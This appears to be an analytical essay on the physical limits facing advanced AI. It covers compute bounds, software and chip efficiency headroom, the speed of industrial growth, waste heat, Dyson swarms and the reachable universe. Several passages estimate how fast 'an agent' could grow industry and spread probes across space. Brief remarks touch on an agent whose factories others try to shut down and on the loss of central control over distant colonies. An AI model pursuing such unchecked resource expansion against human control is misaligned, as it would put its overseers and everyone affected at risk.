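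To estimate the memory, he assumes that the whole kilogram has turned into radiation, because radiation has far more possible arrangements than a solid. A litre of radiation with this much energy has a temperature of 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin and enough entropy to store 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. That is eleven orders of magnitude below the Bekenstein bound, which only a black hole reaches. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times per second, or some ten billion times while light crosses the machine, so most of the computation would have to run in parallel.

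Nobody could build this machine. Its radiation would push outwards with a pressure of about 3 × 10¹⁹ pascals, hundreds of millions of times what any known material can withstand. The machine would also have to get rid of every wrong bit, and because its surface could radiate only about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second, it could tolerate no more than about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would need fresh energy equal to its entire mass every nanosecond or so.

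Squeezing a one-kilogram computer into a black hole would leave its maximum speed unchanged but cut its memory to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. The hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they do not have, to determine whether anyone could read an answer from the radiation.

Lloyd also considers ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram has about 10²⁵ nuclei, and at 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second it would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, over a million times the power humanity uses. This heat would limit its computation long before it reached that speed.

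### Relativistic shortcuts

Relativity seems to let a user get more computing done in a given time. People who accelerate age less than those who coast, so a user could start a long calculation, fly off, and meet the computer again when it had finished. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, call the ratio of the computer's time to the user's time the time advantage, α. By their formula, a user who accelerates at the strength of Earth's gravity for ten years of their own time could give a coasting computer about 170 years to run, so α is about 17.

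Their main result is a limit on α. Empty space appears warm to anyone who accelerates, which physicists call the Unruh effect, and the temperature rises with the acceleration. If the user can survive temperatures up to T, then after a time τ on the user's clock

ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ

The limit is very loose. At room temperature, it allows ln α to grow by about 10¹⁴ every second, and the acceleration would kill the user long before the heat did. The limit matters because it keeps α finite. Some solutions of general relativity, including certain rotating, charged black holes, appear to give a computer infinite time while the user waits for a finite time. Such a computer could solve problems that no ordinary program can. Borsten and Kim find that quantum effects block these schemes too, although part of their argument relies on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity. They also don't consider users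 who consist purely of information and travel as a signal at the speed of light.

Even where the trick works, it doesn't avoid the limits on energy, because a computer that runs for 170 years needs enough energy for all 170 years.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer showed that the minimum heat of kT ln 2, known as Landauer's limit, applies only to operations that lose information. John von Neumann had guessed that it applied to every operation. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be worked out from its output. Because no information is lost, in principle the gate need not give off any heat.

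In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps. A Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which stay unchanged. But intermediate results pile up in memory. Bennett's method runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them.

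A reversible computer still needs blank memory to record its answer, and that memory has to be erased first. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that a machine with a ready supply of blank bits can acquire information while releasing arbitrarily little heat. But once the energy needed to prepare those bits is counted, a machine that keeps reusing the same memory is again bound by Landauer's limit. So reversible computing helps most when a long calculation has a short answer. It also can't avoid the heat from correcting errors, since the machine has to erase the wrong bits, releasing kT ln 2 for each.

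Practical reversible circuits move charge slowly and recover most of the energy afterwards. Halving the speed roughly halves the loss per operation, but the machine then needs about twice as many circuits for the same output. Lloyd reported in 2000 that electronic circuits of this type with considerably lower losses already existed. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested a chip with circuits that recover part of their energy. These are small demonstrations, and no data centre yet runs on reversible processors.

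### The room above present machines: software

In March 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, published *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which estimates how much further AI could progress. Measured in effective compute (computing work multiplied by software efficiency), the estimated gains are about 12 orders of magnitude from software, 6 from chips, 5 from making more chips with energy captured on Earth, and 9 more from capturing all the Sun's output, for a total of about 32.

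The software figure starts with a comparison between AI training and human learning. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, thirty years of learning take about 10²⁴ FLOP. Forethought supposed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹ FLOP, and that GPT-6 would be as useful per computation as a person. On these assumptions, human learning would be about 100,000 times as efficient as the model's training.

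Human learning could presumably be improved on as well. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* lists seven possible gains.

| Possible gain over human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| More data for each connection in the brain | 10 | 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 | 10 |
| Data of better quality | 3 | 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 | 100 |
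| Combining the best of human variation | 3 | 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 | 30 |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 | 10 |
| All seven multiplied | 7,290 | 9 × 10¹³ |

Multiplying the gains gives about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the top of that range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, then adds the earlier five orders of magnitude to get 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

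Forethought's assumption about GPT-6's training compute now looks too high. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but it no longer publishes how much compute it uses for training. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, calculates that the $140 billion training systems companies might build for 2028 would support runs of only about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, after a 2,000-fold rise in computing speed since 2022. At that rate of growth, a run in 2026 would reach about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about one twenty-fifth of what Forethought assumed. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* finds that chip supply could allow runs of 10²⁹ FLOP or more by 2030.

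Correcting this lowers the estimate by about 1.4 orders of magnitude, if GPT-6 does match a person per computation. That condition matters more than the name of the model. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* uses the same 10²⁹ as the training compute of the first AI at the level of top humans. The paper with the seven gains uses 10²⁸ for a similar system and gets a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure of 12.

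The gains are mostly guesses that Forethought collected in interviews. The largest comes from a rule of thumb that a language model should learn from about 20 pieces of data for each of its adjustable numbers. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but, at one piece of data per second, takes in only 10⁹ pieces in thirty years, far fewer than the rule calls for. However, a second of sight and sound contains much more information than a word of text, so the size of the shortage depends heavily on what counts as a piece of data. Forethought's own reason for scepticism is that nobody has seen gains this large before. The clearest precedent is a hundredfold improvement in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years.

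### Better chips and more of them

The estimate for chips is based on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases about 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought estimated that chips in early 2025 performed 10¹³ FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit.

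Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip is rated at about 1.75 × 10¹⁶ eight-bit operations per second and draws roughly two kilowatts, which works out to about 9 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. The gap is therefore still 6.5 orders of magnitude, and the 2025 figure was a little generous. Chips in use perform far below their ratings. An H100 in a large cluster uses about 1,500 watts, including its share of cooling and networking, and does some 4 × 10¹⁴ useful 16-bit operations per second. By that measure the gap was nearly eight orders of magnitude.

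It is less clear how much of the gap engineers could ever close, because most of the energy isn't used for arithmetic. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (1 femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 500 operations on it. Epoch AI expects present chip technology to improve by a factor of about 200, or a little over two orders of magnitude, before it reaches its limits. Closing the remaining four orders of magnitude would require a technology that nobody has yet.

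Removing the heat would be difficult even if computers used the least energy per bit that physics allows. DSHR's Blog (2026) recounts a 2003 calculation by Zhirnov, Cavin, Hutchby and Bourianoff for an array of switches at the highest possible density. At that minimum energy, the array would give off 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimetre, compared with about 6,000 watts per square centimetre from the surface of the Sun.

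Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* cites a projection that the electricity used by AI servers will grow by 30 per cent a year, a rate at which it would take about 18 years to grow a hundredfold. Forethought then multiplies by a further 3,000 for solar power on Earth. If that factor applies to today's electricity supply of about 3.4 terawatts, the result is about 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly an eighth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. If it applies to all the energy people use, solar panels would have to turn about two-thirds of that sunlight into power, which is hardly credible.

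The step to using the Sun's full output is the easiest to check. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so another factor of a billion is physically available. AI chips drew something like 3 to 10 gigawatts on Forethought's figures, and the Sun's output is about 17 orders of magnitude greater. Forethought's figure of 14 orders of magnitude for production is therefore cautious as a physical limit. A commenter on the forum copy of *Three types of intelligence explosion* likewise called the solar figure well grounded and the ones for software and chips "super speculative".

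### Fast transistors and efficient brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue from speed instead of energy. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that transistors switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times per second. Even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor steps in sequence, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. They argue that human-like thinking probably needs no more sequential steps than that, though they don't claim that a thousand steps would simulate a neuron in detail.

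The argument seems right about what speed permits, but the other limits still apply. A signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain at 100 metres per second. To keep the same proportion at 10,000 times the speed, a machine must send signals across itself in 150 nanoseconds, so at the speed of light it can be up to 45 metres wide. It would draw 200 kilowatts at the brain's energy efficiency, and both the size limit and the power are manageable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that speeds millions or even billions of times human are physically possible. At a billion times, the same machine would have to be less than half a millimetre wide and would draw 20 gigawatts, so it would need to be vastly more efficient than a brain or work in a very different way.

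Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, doubts that machines can be vastly more efficient than the brain, because he thinks the brain is already close to the energy limit for the kind of work it does. A simple calculation at first seems to contradict him. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, with 10 bit erasures per operation, Landauer's limit is about 30 microwatts. The brain uses 20 watts, nearly 700,000 times as much.

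Cannell replies that kT ln 2 is the wrong standard for a working device. Random heat can push a bit over an energy barrier of height B with a probability of about e^(−B/kT). At B = kT ln 2, that probability is one in two, which is too high for the bit to be useful. For an error rate of one in 10¹⁵, the barrier must be about 50 times higher. A synapse also handles graded signals, which takes many particles, and the brain uses much of its energy sending signals along its wiring. He argues that little of the brain's energy use is waste once all this is counted. He has also estimated that early human-level AI might need about a kilowatt per agent. At that rate, the world's entire energy use would support 20 billion agents, only two or three times the number of people.

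Cannell's critics have good answers on the physics. An energy barrier has to be high, but a machine need not lose that energy each time, and reversible circuits are designed to recover it. A signal also need not use energy for every nanometre it travels, since a pulse of light in a glass fibre goes for kilometres with very little loss. However, optical parts are bulky, and nobody has packed them as densely as neurons. Cannell's argument is therefore stronger for machines that resemble brains than for all the machines physics allows.

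Others have replied that energy costs too little to matter. A kilowatt costs roughly $2,000 a year, which is trivial for an agent that can do skilled work, and Cannell agrees that power would probably not hold back the first such systems. His argument also doesn't address software. The brain's neurons may use energy efficiently, but its method of multiplying is very inefficient. A person who spends five minutes multiplying two ten-digit numbers uses about 6,000 joules of brain energy, while a chip uses less than a billionth of a joule.

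### Why a trillion times the compute is not a trillion times the ability

The forum copy of *Three types of intelligence explosion* estimates that, if the recent relationship between compute and ability holds, all the remaining possible improvements in software would be worth about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That may be a great deal of ability, but it would take a more than trillionfold increase in effective compute.

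Part of the reason is that extra workers get in one another's way. Forethought's central guess is that doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of 2^0.3, or 1.23. A million times as many researchers would then speed it up about 63 times. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that ideas tend to become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. He also notes that recent models of runaway AI progress mostly measure efficiency, so they describe an explosion of labour. A billion copies of a competent engineer differ from one mind that understands what no engineer does. Ord regards these models as something of a lower bound, though, since the copies could also work on making a smarter successor.

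Some tasks also become harder much faster than computers improve. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play needs 35 times as much computing for each extra move it looks ahead. With twelve orders of magnitude more computing, it could look fewer than eight moves further, counting both sides' moves. Real programs look much further ahead because they have better methods for choosing which moves to examine, which let them skip most lines of play.

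In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala describes a general argument that he attributes to Anderson and Lawrence. The argument is that the world is so unpredictable that looking further ahead means checking exponentially more possibilities, so beyond some point extra intelligence brings little benefit. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are anywhere near them.

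## Energy, materials and the speed of industrial growth

However good its software, an agent that wants more computers, robots or power stations needs ore, heat to turn the ore into metal, and machines to turn the metal into more machines. If it already has all the cognitive labour it can use, and robots that can do any manual job, its growth depends on how fast machines can make more machines, and every step takes energy.

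### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it needs to produce as much energy as went into building it. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules (MJ, or millions of joules) to build and produces 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days. If an agent spends all its power P on building more panels, and T is the payback time, then

dP/dt = P/T

so P grows as e^(t/T) and doubles every T ln 2, or about 0.69 T. Ten-day panels can therefore double every 6.9 days at best. If the agent spends half its power on other things, doubling takes twice as long. An economy that runs on these panels can't keep growing faster than they do, because everything else it makes needs energy too.

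Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. An economy that ran on them could double no faster than about every eight months, regardless of how intelligent its managers were.

### Growth with the methods we have

Binder (2026), a physicist at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Rich economies now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody could staff them. If factories could also make the workers, the economy could reinvest most of its output and growth would compound.

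To estimate the speed, he uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything.

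A toy economy that makes only power and machines shows how this works. Adding one unit a year to the power supply takes 0.5 units of power and 0.2 units of machines. Adding one unit a year to machine production takes 0.3 units of power and 0.1 units of machines. If both sectors grow at the same rate g, their outputs P and M must satisfy

P = g(0.5P + 0.3M) and M = g(0.2P + 0.1M)

The solution is a growth rate of g ≈ 1.6 a year, with about 2.6 units of power for each unit of machines. The payback time of power alone, 0.5 years, would allow a rate of 1/0.5, or 2 a year. The whole economy grows more slowly because power stations also need machines, which need power.

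Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same calculation with about 400 sectors and 2017 data. In his version, robots and computers replace workers, factories run nearly round the clock, and there are no offices or other things that exist only for human staff.

| Assumptions | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods, no construction delays | 1.15 | 7 months |
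| Present methods, with the shortest credible delays | 0.88 | 9 months |
| All-electric economy on present solar panels, no delays | 0.48 | 17 months |
| Methods chosen to suit cheap robot labour | 1 to 2 | 4 to 8 months |

These are continuous rates, so 1.15 a year means output multiplies by e^1.15, or 3.2, every year. Solar power slows growth because the equipment that makes and delivers it has a payback time of 1.6 years in these tables, far longer than that of any other sector. But free energy would raise the 1.15 only to about 1.5, since machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

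The last row relies partly on old technology. For seventy years, manufacturers have replaced workers with costly equipment, which makes sense when labour is expensive. When labour is nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery can be the better investment. Binder calculates that the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947.

All of these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no present economy has. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly the present American economy could reach that mix without cutting anyone's consumption. Machinery and metals double within months, but energy can't double within the first two years, even with full reinvestment. With plausible delays and savings, it takes about four years, and the next doubling takes about two more. The size of the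 initial investment matters surprisingly little. In a simplified version of the calculation, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 per cent of GDP into automated industries, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1 per cent.

### A solar film that pays for itself in days

Binder then asks how much better a solar power system could be if engineers designed it to reproduce quickly instead of to last. His panel is a plastic film with two light-absorbing layers, each 0.5 micrometres thick. Each square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 MJ to make. In a sunny place, it delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it generates the energy needed to make the film, excluding the rest of the system, in 28 hours.

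Transmission and storage lengthen the time a power system needs to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If the power has to travel 1,000 kilometres and some of it has to be stored for the night, building the complete system takes 0.90 MJ for each watt it delivers, which the system produces in 10.4 days. Nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into cables, converters and pylons. The batteries use iron ore, which is almost free, but they return only about 55 per cent of the energy used to charge them.

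The factories need energy too, and in a fast-growing economy most of them are so new that they have produced little to set against it. He writes the resulting limit on the growth rate λ as

λ(T₀ + λK) = 1

where T₀ is the payback time without factories (10.4 days) and K measures the energy tied up in the factories (154 square days). This gives λ = 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises that to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with and without storage and long cables, the limit is between 9 and 23 days. With factories as heavy as today's, it is about a month.

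This result depends only partly on thermochemistry. The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making a kilogram of each material from what is in the ground and the air. For aluminium, the minimum is about 29 MJ, while present practice uses about 76 MJ, counting the fuel burned to generate the electricity. The best iron and aluminium plants already use within a factor of about two of the minimum, and decades of effort have barely reduced their energy use. No agent could make the 1,000-kilometre system, as designed, with less than the minimum energy for its materials. At that minimum, its payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4.

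But physics doesn't fix how many kilograms the system needs for each watt, and the design depends on several assumptions about that:

- Robots do all the work, at an energy cost of about a kilowatt each.
- Panels and batteries last one year, instead of the 25 years usual for solar farms.
- The panels use perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light very well. Cells with two such layers have turned 28 per cent of sunlight into electricity in the laboratory, but nobody makes them on a large scale.
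- A catalyst in the batteries survives for a year, although researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours.
- The factories stand close together, so materials never wait.

The last assumption has a limited effect, since the doubling time stays within about a month even with a twelve-day delay at every link in the supply chain. The estimates of factory size are less reliable, because an AI model, Claude, produced many of them and nobody has built the factories.

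Raw materials would not stop the first few doublings. A system of this design that delivered 100 terawatts, five times the power humanity now uses, would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. But other cell designs could avoid caesium, and seawater contains plenty of iodine. Copper would start to run short at about 1,000 terawatts, but aluminium can replace it in most wiring.

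The calculation includes the machines that the power system needs, but otherwise leaves out the industries that make robots, vehicles and computer chips. Binder thinks these industries could be the tighter limit, and says they are harder to analyse from first principles. His result is therefore that energy doesn't prevent an economy from doubling in weeks, but it's still open whether the rest of the economy could keep up.

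Physics allows doubling times shorter than two weeks. Some algae double every couple of hours, though they don't generate electricity or send it anywhere. If molecular manufacturing is feasible, tiny machines that use power where they collect it could avoid most of the cables, and the energy supply might then double in a few days.

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note, estimates similar speeds by a different method. It divides industrial growth into three stages.

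In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, for example through phones that monitor their work and give advice. Forethought estimates that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office staff who move to manual jobs would double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold. The tripling looks high. Binder's series also considers the gap between average and excellent factories, and attributes only about a third of it to things AI could supply, such as good management. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement errors.

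In the second stage, robots build the factories that build robots. Forethought expects the first doubling of the robot population to take about a year and checks this with two estimates. First, American manufacturers own physical capital worth about two years of the value they add, which suggests a doubling time of two years if factories run no better than they do now. Second, a $100,000 robot that did the work of six people, each paid $40,000 a year, would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens the five-month estimate to one or two years because new factories cost far more when their owners need the money back within a year, then shortens it again because AI would replace the expensive human engineers.

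Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it takes three, and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and so on. After 18 doublings, or just under six years, the doubling time would be below six days and there would be about 260,000 times as many robots. If the robots and their factories drew 10 gigawatts at the start, they would by then draw 2,600 terawatts, or 130 times as much as humanity uses today.

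The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything. Forethought bases its estimate of how fast these machines could multiply on biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so machines with at least some ability to process information might multiply at similar rates. This is fair evidence that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but a fruit fly gets its food ready-made from other organisms and doesn't need a chip factory to reproduce.

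### Chips, delays and people

Long delays limit growth even when machines are very productive. Suppose capital could reproduce at a rate a if it were usable at once, but every new machine takes a time τ to come into service. The actual growth rate λ then satisfies

λ = a e^(−λτ)

If the machines' productivity, a, is 4 per year and the delay is six months, the growth rate, λ, is 1.7 per year and output doubles in about five months. Making the machines twice as productive raises λ only to 2.4 and shortens the doubling time to three and a half months. Beyond a certain point, an agent gains more by shortening the delays than by improving the machines.

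Some delays are hard to shorten. Precast concrete needs about two weeks to cure. The brick lining of a new furnace must be heated slowly or it will crack. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in the factory, and a new chip factory needs many more months before most of its chips work. In his fastest scenario, Binder assumes that AI could cut a chip's time in the factory to about 30 days, but he leaves the curing time of concrete unchanged.

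One reader of Binder's series thought it very plausible that chip production would be the bottleneck, because the sector is very complex and has long lead times. Another suggested that this might be true of the most advanced chips but that production of less advanced ones could grow quickly. Binder replied to the first reader that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that if they take a long time to make, the economy can build more chip factories earlier. This addresses the concern about cost better than the one about complexity, because even a small industry can delay all the others if nothing can replace its products. Binder concedes that he hasn't studied chips in detail and that the problem could be hidden inside a larger sector.

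His growth rates also assume that the robots and the AI have already been developed. For the solar film, that leaves out a lot of slow work. The simplest way to find out whether a panel or a catalyst survives a year outdoors is to test it outdoors for a year. Harsher conditions speed up the test, but the agent then has to know that they age the material in the same way. Intelligence helps an agent choose better experiments, and it may need fewer of them. Even so, people have repeatedly tried and failed to replace the wasteful process for making titanium.

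Some tasks may still need humans. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. This assumes that the freed workers are able and willing to do the remaining task. Even then, twentyfold growth is only a little over four doublings.

Binder's model sets the time that permits and regulation take to zero. He accepts that governments would slow growth, but doubts that they could stop it for good, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than the rest. This is a reasonable argument that a worldwide ban wouldn't be permanent, but it gives no estimate of how many years the delay would last, and it doesn't cover an agent whose factories other people are trying to shut down. The person who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast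 Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the work shows that such growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

### The waste-heat limit

If humanity's energy consumption doubled every year, it would rise a hundredfold, from 20 terawatts today to 2,000 terawatts, in under seven years (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings). Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, averaging 3.9 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres.

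Machines that released 3.9 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface would affect its heat balance about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight and has to radiate as much into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the Earth would have to warm by about 1 °C to radiate another 3.9 watts. Water vapour and melting ice would amplify that to perhaps 3 °C over time. The machines' heat would stop when they did, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air. But if the number of machines keeps doubling, the extra heat reaches 39 watts per square metre in the tenth year, enough to warm the Earth by about 10 °C before any amplification.

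*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, describes a more dramatic version by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, who set the limit at the point where the Earth's surface would reach 100 °C. They calculate that growth of 15 per cent a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity use, would reach that limit in 67 years, after an increase of about 22,000 times. They attribute 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity to AI, or some 50 gigawatts, and 22,000 times that would add only about 2 watts per square metre. Their date therefore holds only if all human energy use starts growing as fast as AI's. As the post notes, the Earth would also become uninhabitable long before the oceans boiled.

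The limit applies to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the Earth. Zhu and Zhu (2026) explain in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that solar and wind power redirect heat that was already arriving, whereas fossil fuels and nuclear power add new heat. Fusion would also add new heat, so even a perfect fusion reactor would not avoid the limit.

Solar power also causes some extra warming, because panels are dark. Sunny places receive about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre on average. If a panel reflects 20 percentage points less light than the desert sand beneath it, that area absorbs an extra 40 watts per square metre, as much as Binder's film produces in electricity. Panels over dark ground or the sea would cause much less extra warming.

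Land area also limits solar power on Earth. At 40 watts per square metre, generating 2,000 terawatts would take about a third of all land, and covering all of it would yield some 6,000 terawatts. That is 300 times present consumption, or just over eight doublings. Fast growth on Earth could therefore last only about eight years at one doubling a year, or a little over four months at Binder's doubling time of 16 days.

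The largest AI data centre of 2026 draws about one gigawatt. Spread over the whole planet, its heat comes to two millionths of a watt per square metre. Present data centres can heat their neighbourhoods and strain the local grid, but reaching the 2,000-terawatt limit would take two million centres of this size, or about 21 doublings from one.

### Collectors in space and the Dyson swarm

A solar collector in space can catch sunlight that would have missed the Earth and radiate its waste heat away from the Earth. This doesn't change the Earth's heat balance if the machines that use the power are also in space. If the collector beams the power down, that power ends up as heat on Earth.

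Zhu and Zhu point out that cooling in space requires a large surface area because heat can escape into a vacuum only as radiation. A panel at room temperature (300 kelvin) radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need at least 1.1 square kilometres of two-sided radiators, plus about 3 square kilometres of solar cells if they convert a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. Both areas are very large compared with present spacecraft, but no physical law rules them out.

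A Dyson swarm extends this to the whole Sun. It has to be a cloud of separate collectors, each in its own orbit, because a solid shell would drift off centre and no known material could hold it up. A complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun needs about 2.8 × 10²³ square metres of collector. At 100 grams per square metre, the weight of Binder's film, the swarm would weigh 2.8 × 10²² kilograms, or about a twelfth of Mercury's mass. Real collectors would also need steering, radiators and radiation shielding, so they could easily weigh several times more. The film's plastics contain hydrogen, which is scarce on Mercury, so the agent would need another design.

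Getting that much material off Mercury takes at least 9 MJ per kilogram, or 2.5 × 10²⁹ joules altogether. The Sun gives off that much energy in 11 minutes, but humanity would take 400 million years to use it at the current rate. So nobody could build a swarm using the Earth's power supply, and the first collectors would have to power the production of more.

Suppose an agent starts with a one-gigawatt plant on Mercury, about as much power as today's largest AI data centre draws. Capturing a quarter of the Sun's output as electricity would take 56 doublings, which is 56 years at one doubling a year or under five years at one a month. So close to the Sun, bare solar film would generate the energy used to make and launch it within a few hours, so the speed of growth would depend on how quickly mines, factories and launchers could copy themselves. The growth rates of American industry are a poor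 guide to that speed, because its factories rely on air, water and short journeys between suppliers.

The swarm would avoid the Earth's heat limit but would have its own. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a complete swarm that sheds all its heat outwards settles at about 120 °C. To run at room temperature, its outer surface would have to be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun and have three times the area. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would also block the Earth's sunlight. The agent could leave a gap for that light and lose almost no energy, because the Earth receives so little of the Sun's output, but no physical law would require it to.

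Whether a swarm is feasible depends on the first few doublings, when a small plant has to mine, refine and manufacture everything it needs without supplies from Earth. Nobody has yet refined a tonne of metal off Earth.

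## How far an agent could reach in space and time

An agent that had surrounded the Sun with collectors could keep growing only by going to other stars. It could in principle reach at least 10²¹ of them. But most of the galaxies astronomers can see are permanently out of reach, because the space between us and them is expanding.

### The reachable universe

Galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together move apart like marks on a stretching rubber band. This expansion is speeding up, which the standard model of cosmology attributes to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills empty space and doesn't thin out as space grows. In this model, the distances between distant galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years.

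Imagine a flash of light that leaves the Earth now, and a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance. The light always travels one light-year per year, but as space stretches, each light-year covers less of the map. If distances doubled exactly every 12 billion years, the light would cross 8.7 billion light-years of the map in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and so on. It would never get further than 17.3 billion. In general, the limit is

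r = ∫ c dt / a(t)

where a(t) is the scale of space at time t compared with today, and the integral runs from now into the infinite future.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the radius of the reachable universe at 16.5 billion light-years, slightly less than it would be if the expansion had already settled into steady doubling. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years, so under 5 per cent of its galaxies are within reach. We see the others by light that left them when they were much closer. Some galaxies inside the limit already recede faster than light, but a signal can still catch them because the expansion carries the signal along too.

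The reachable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, and a delay of a billion years would put about 20 per cent out of reach. Ord points out that a year of preparation makes up for the lost galaxies if it raises the chance of success by one part in five billion. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity binds to ours, will still be within reach.

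An agent's maximum range is proportional to its speed, so at a steady tenth of the speed of light it could reach only a thousandth of the volume that light could. Machines that must report back can go at most half as far as light could, which leaves about two billion galaxies. No message from a colony beyond that distance would ever get home, which also limits central control.

### A probe for every galaxy

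*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) concludes that a Dyson swarm could supply enough energy in six hours to launch probes to every galaxy in range.

Each probe carries a replicator, which lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself from local material. One estimate of the replicator's mass is 30 grams. This is based on a one-gram acorn, which can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, with extra mass for an AI and some manipulator arms. Storing the plans would be easy, since a gram of diamond that used two kinds of carbon atom as bits could hold about twenty times all the world's data, by an estimate from around 2011. The upper limit for the replicator's mass is 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed 1980 design.

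A launcher at home can accelerate the probe, but nothing at the destination will stop it, so it has to carry its own brakes. Close to the speed of light, the rocket equation becomes

Δv = c tanh((vₑ/c) ln(m₀/m₁))

where, as in Tsiolkovsky's version, vₑ is the exhaust speed and m₀ and m₁ are the masses with and without fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg give a fusion rocket an exhaust speed of 8.4 per cent of the speed of light. To stop from 80 per cent, it must start with about 450,000 times its final mass, so 30 grams of replicator need almost 14 tonnes of rocket. Stopping from 99 per cent would take over a billion tonnes.

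| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies in range | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
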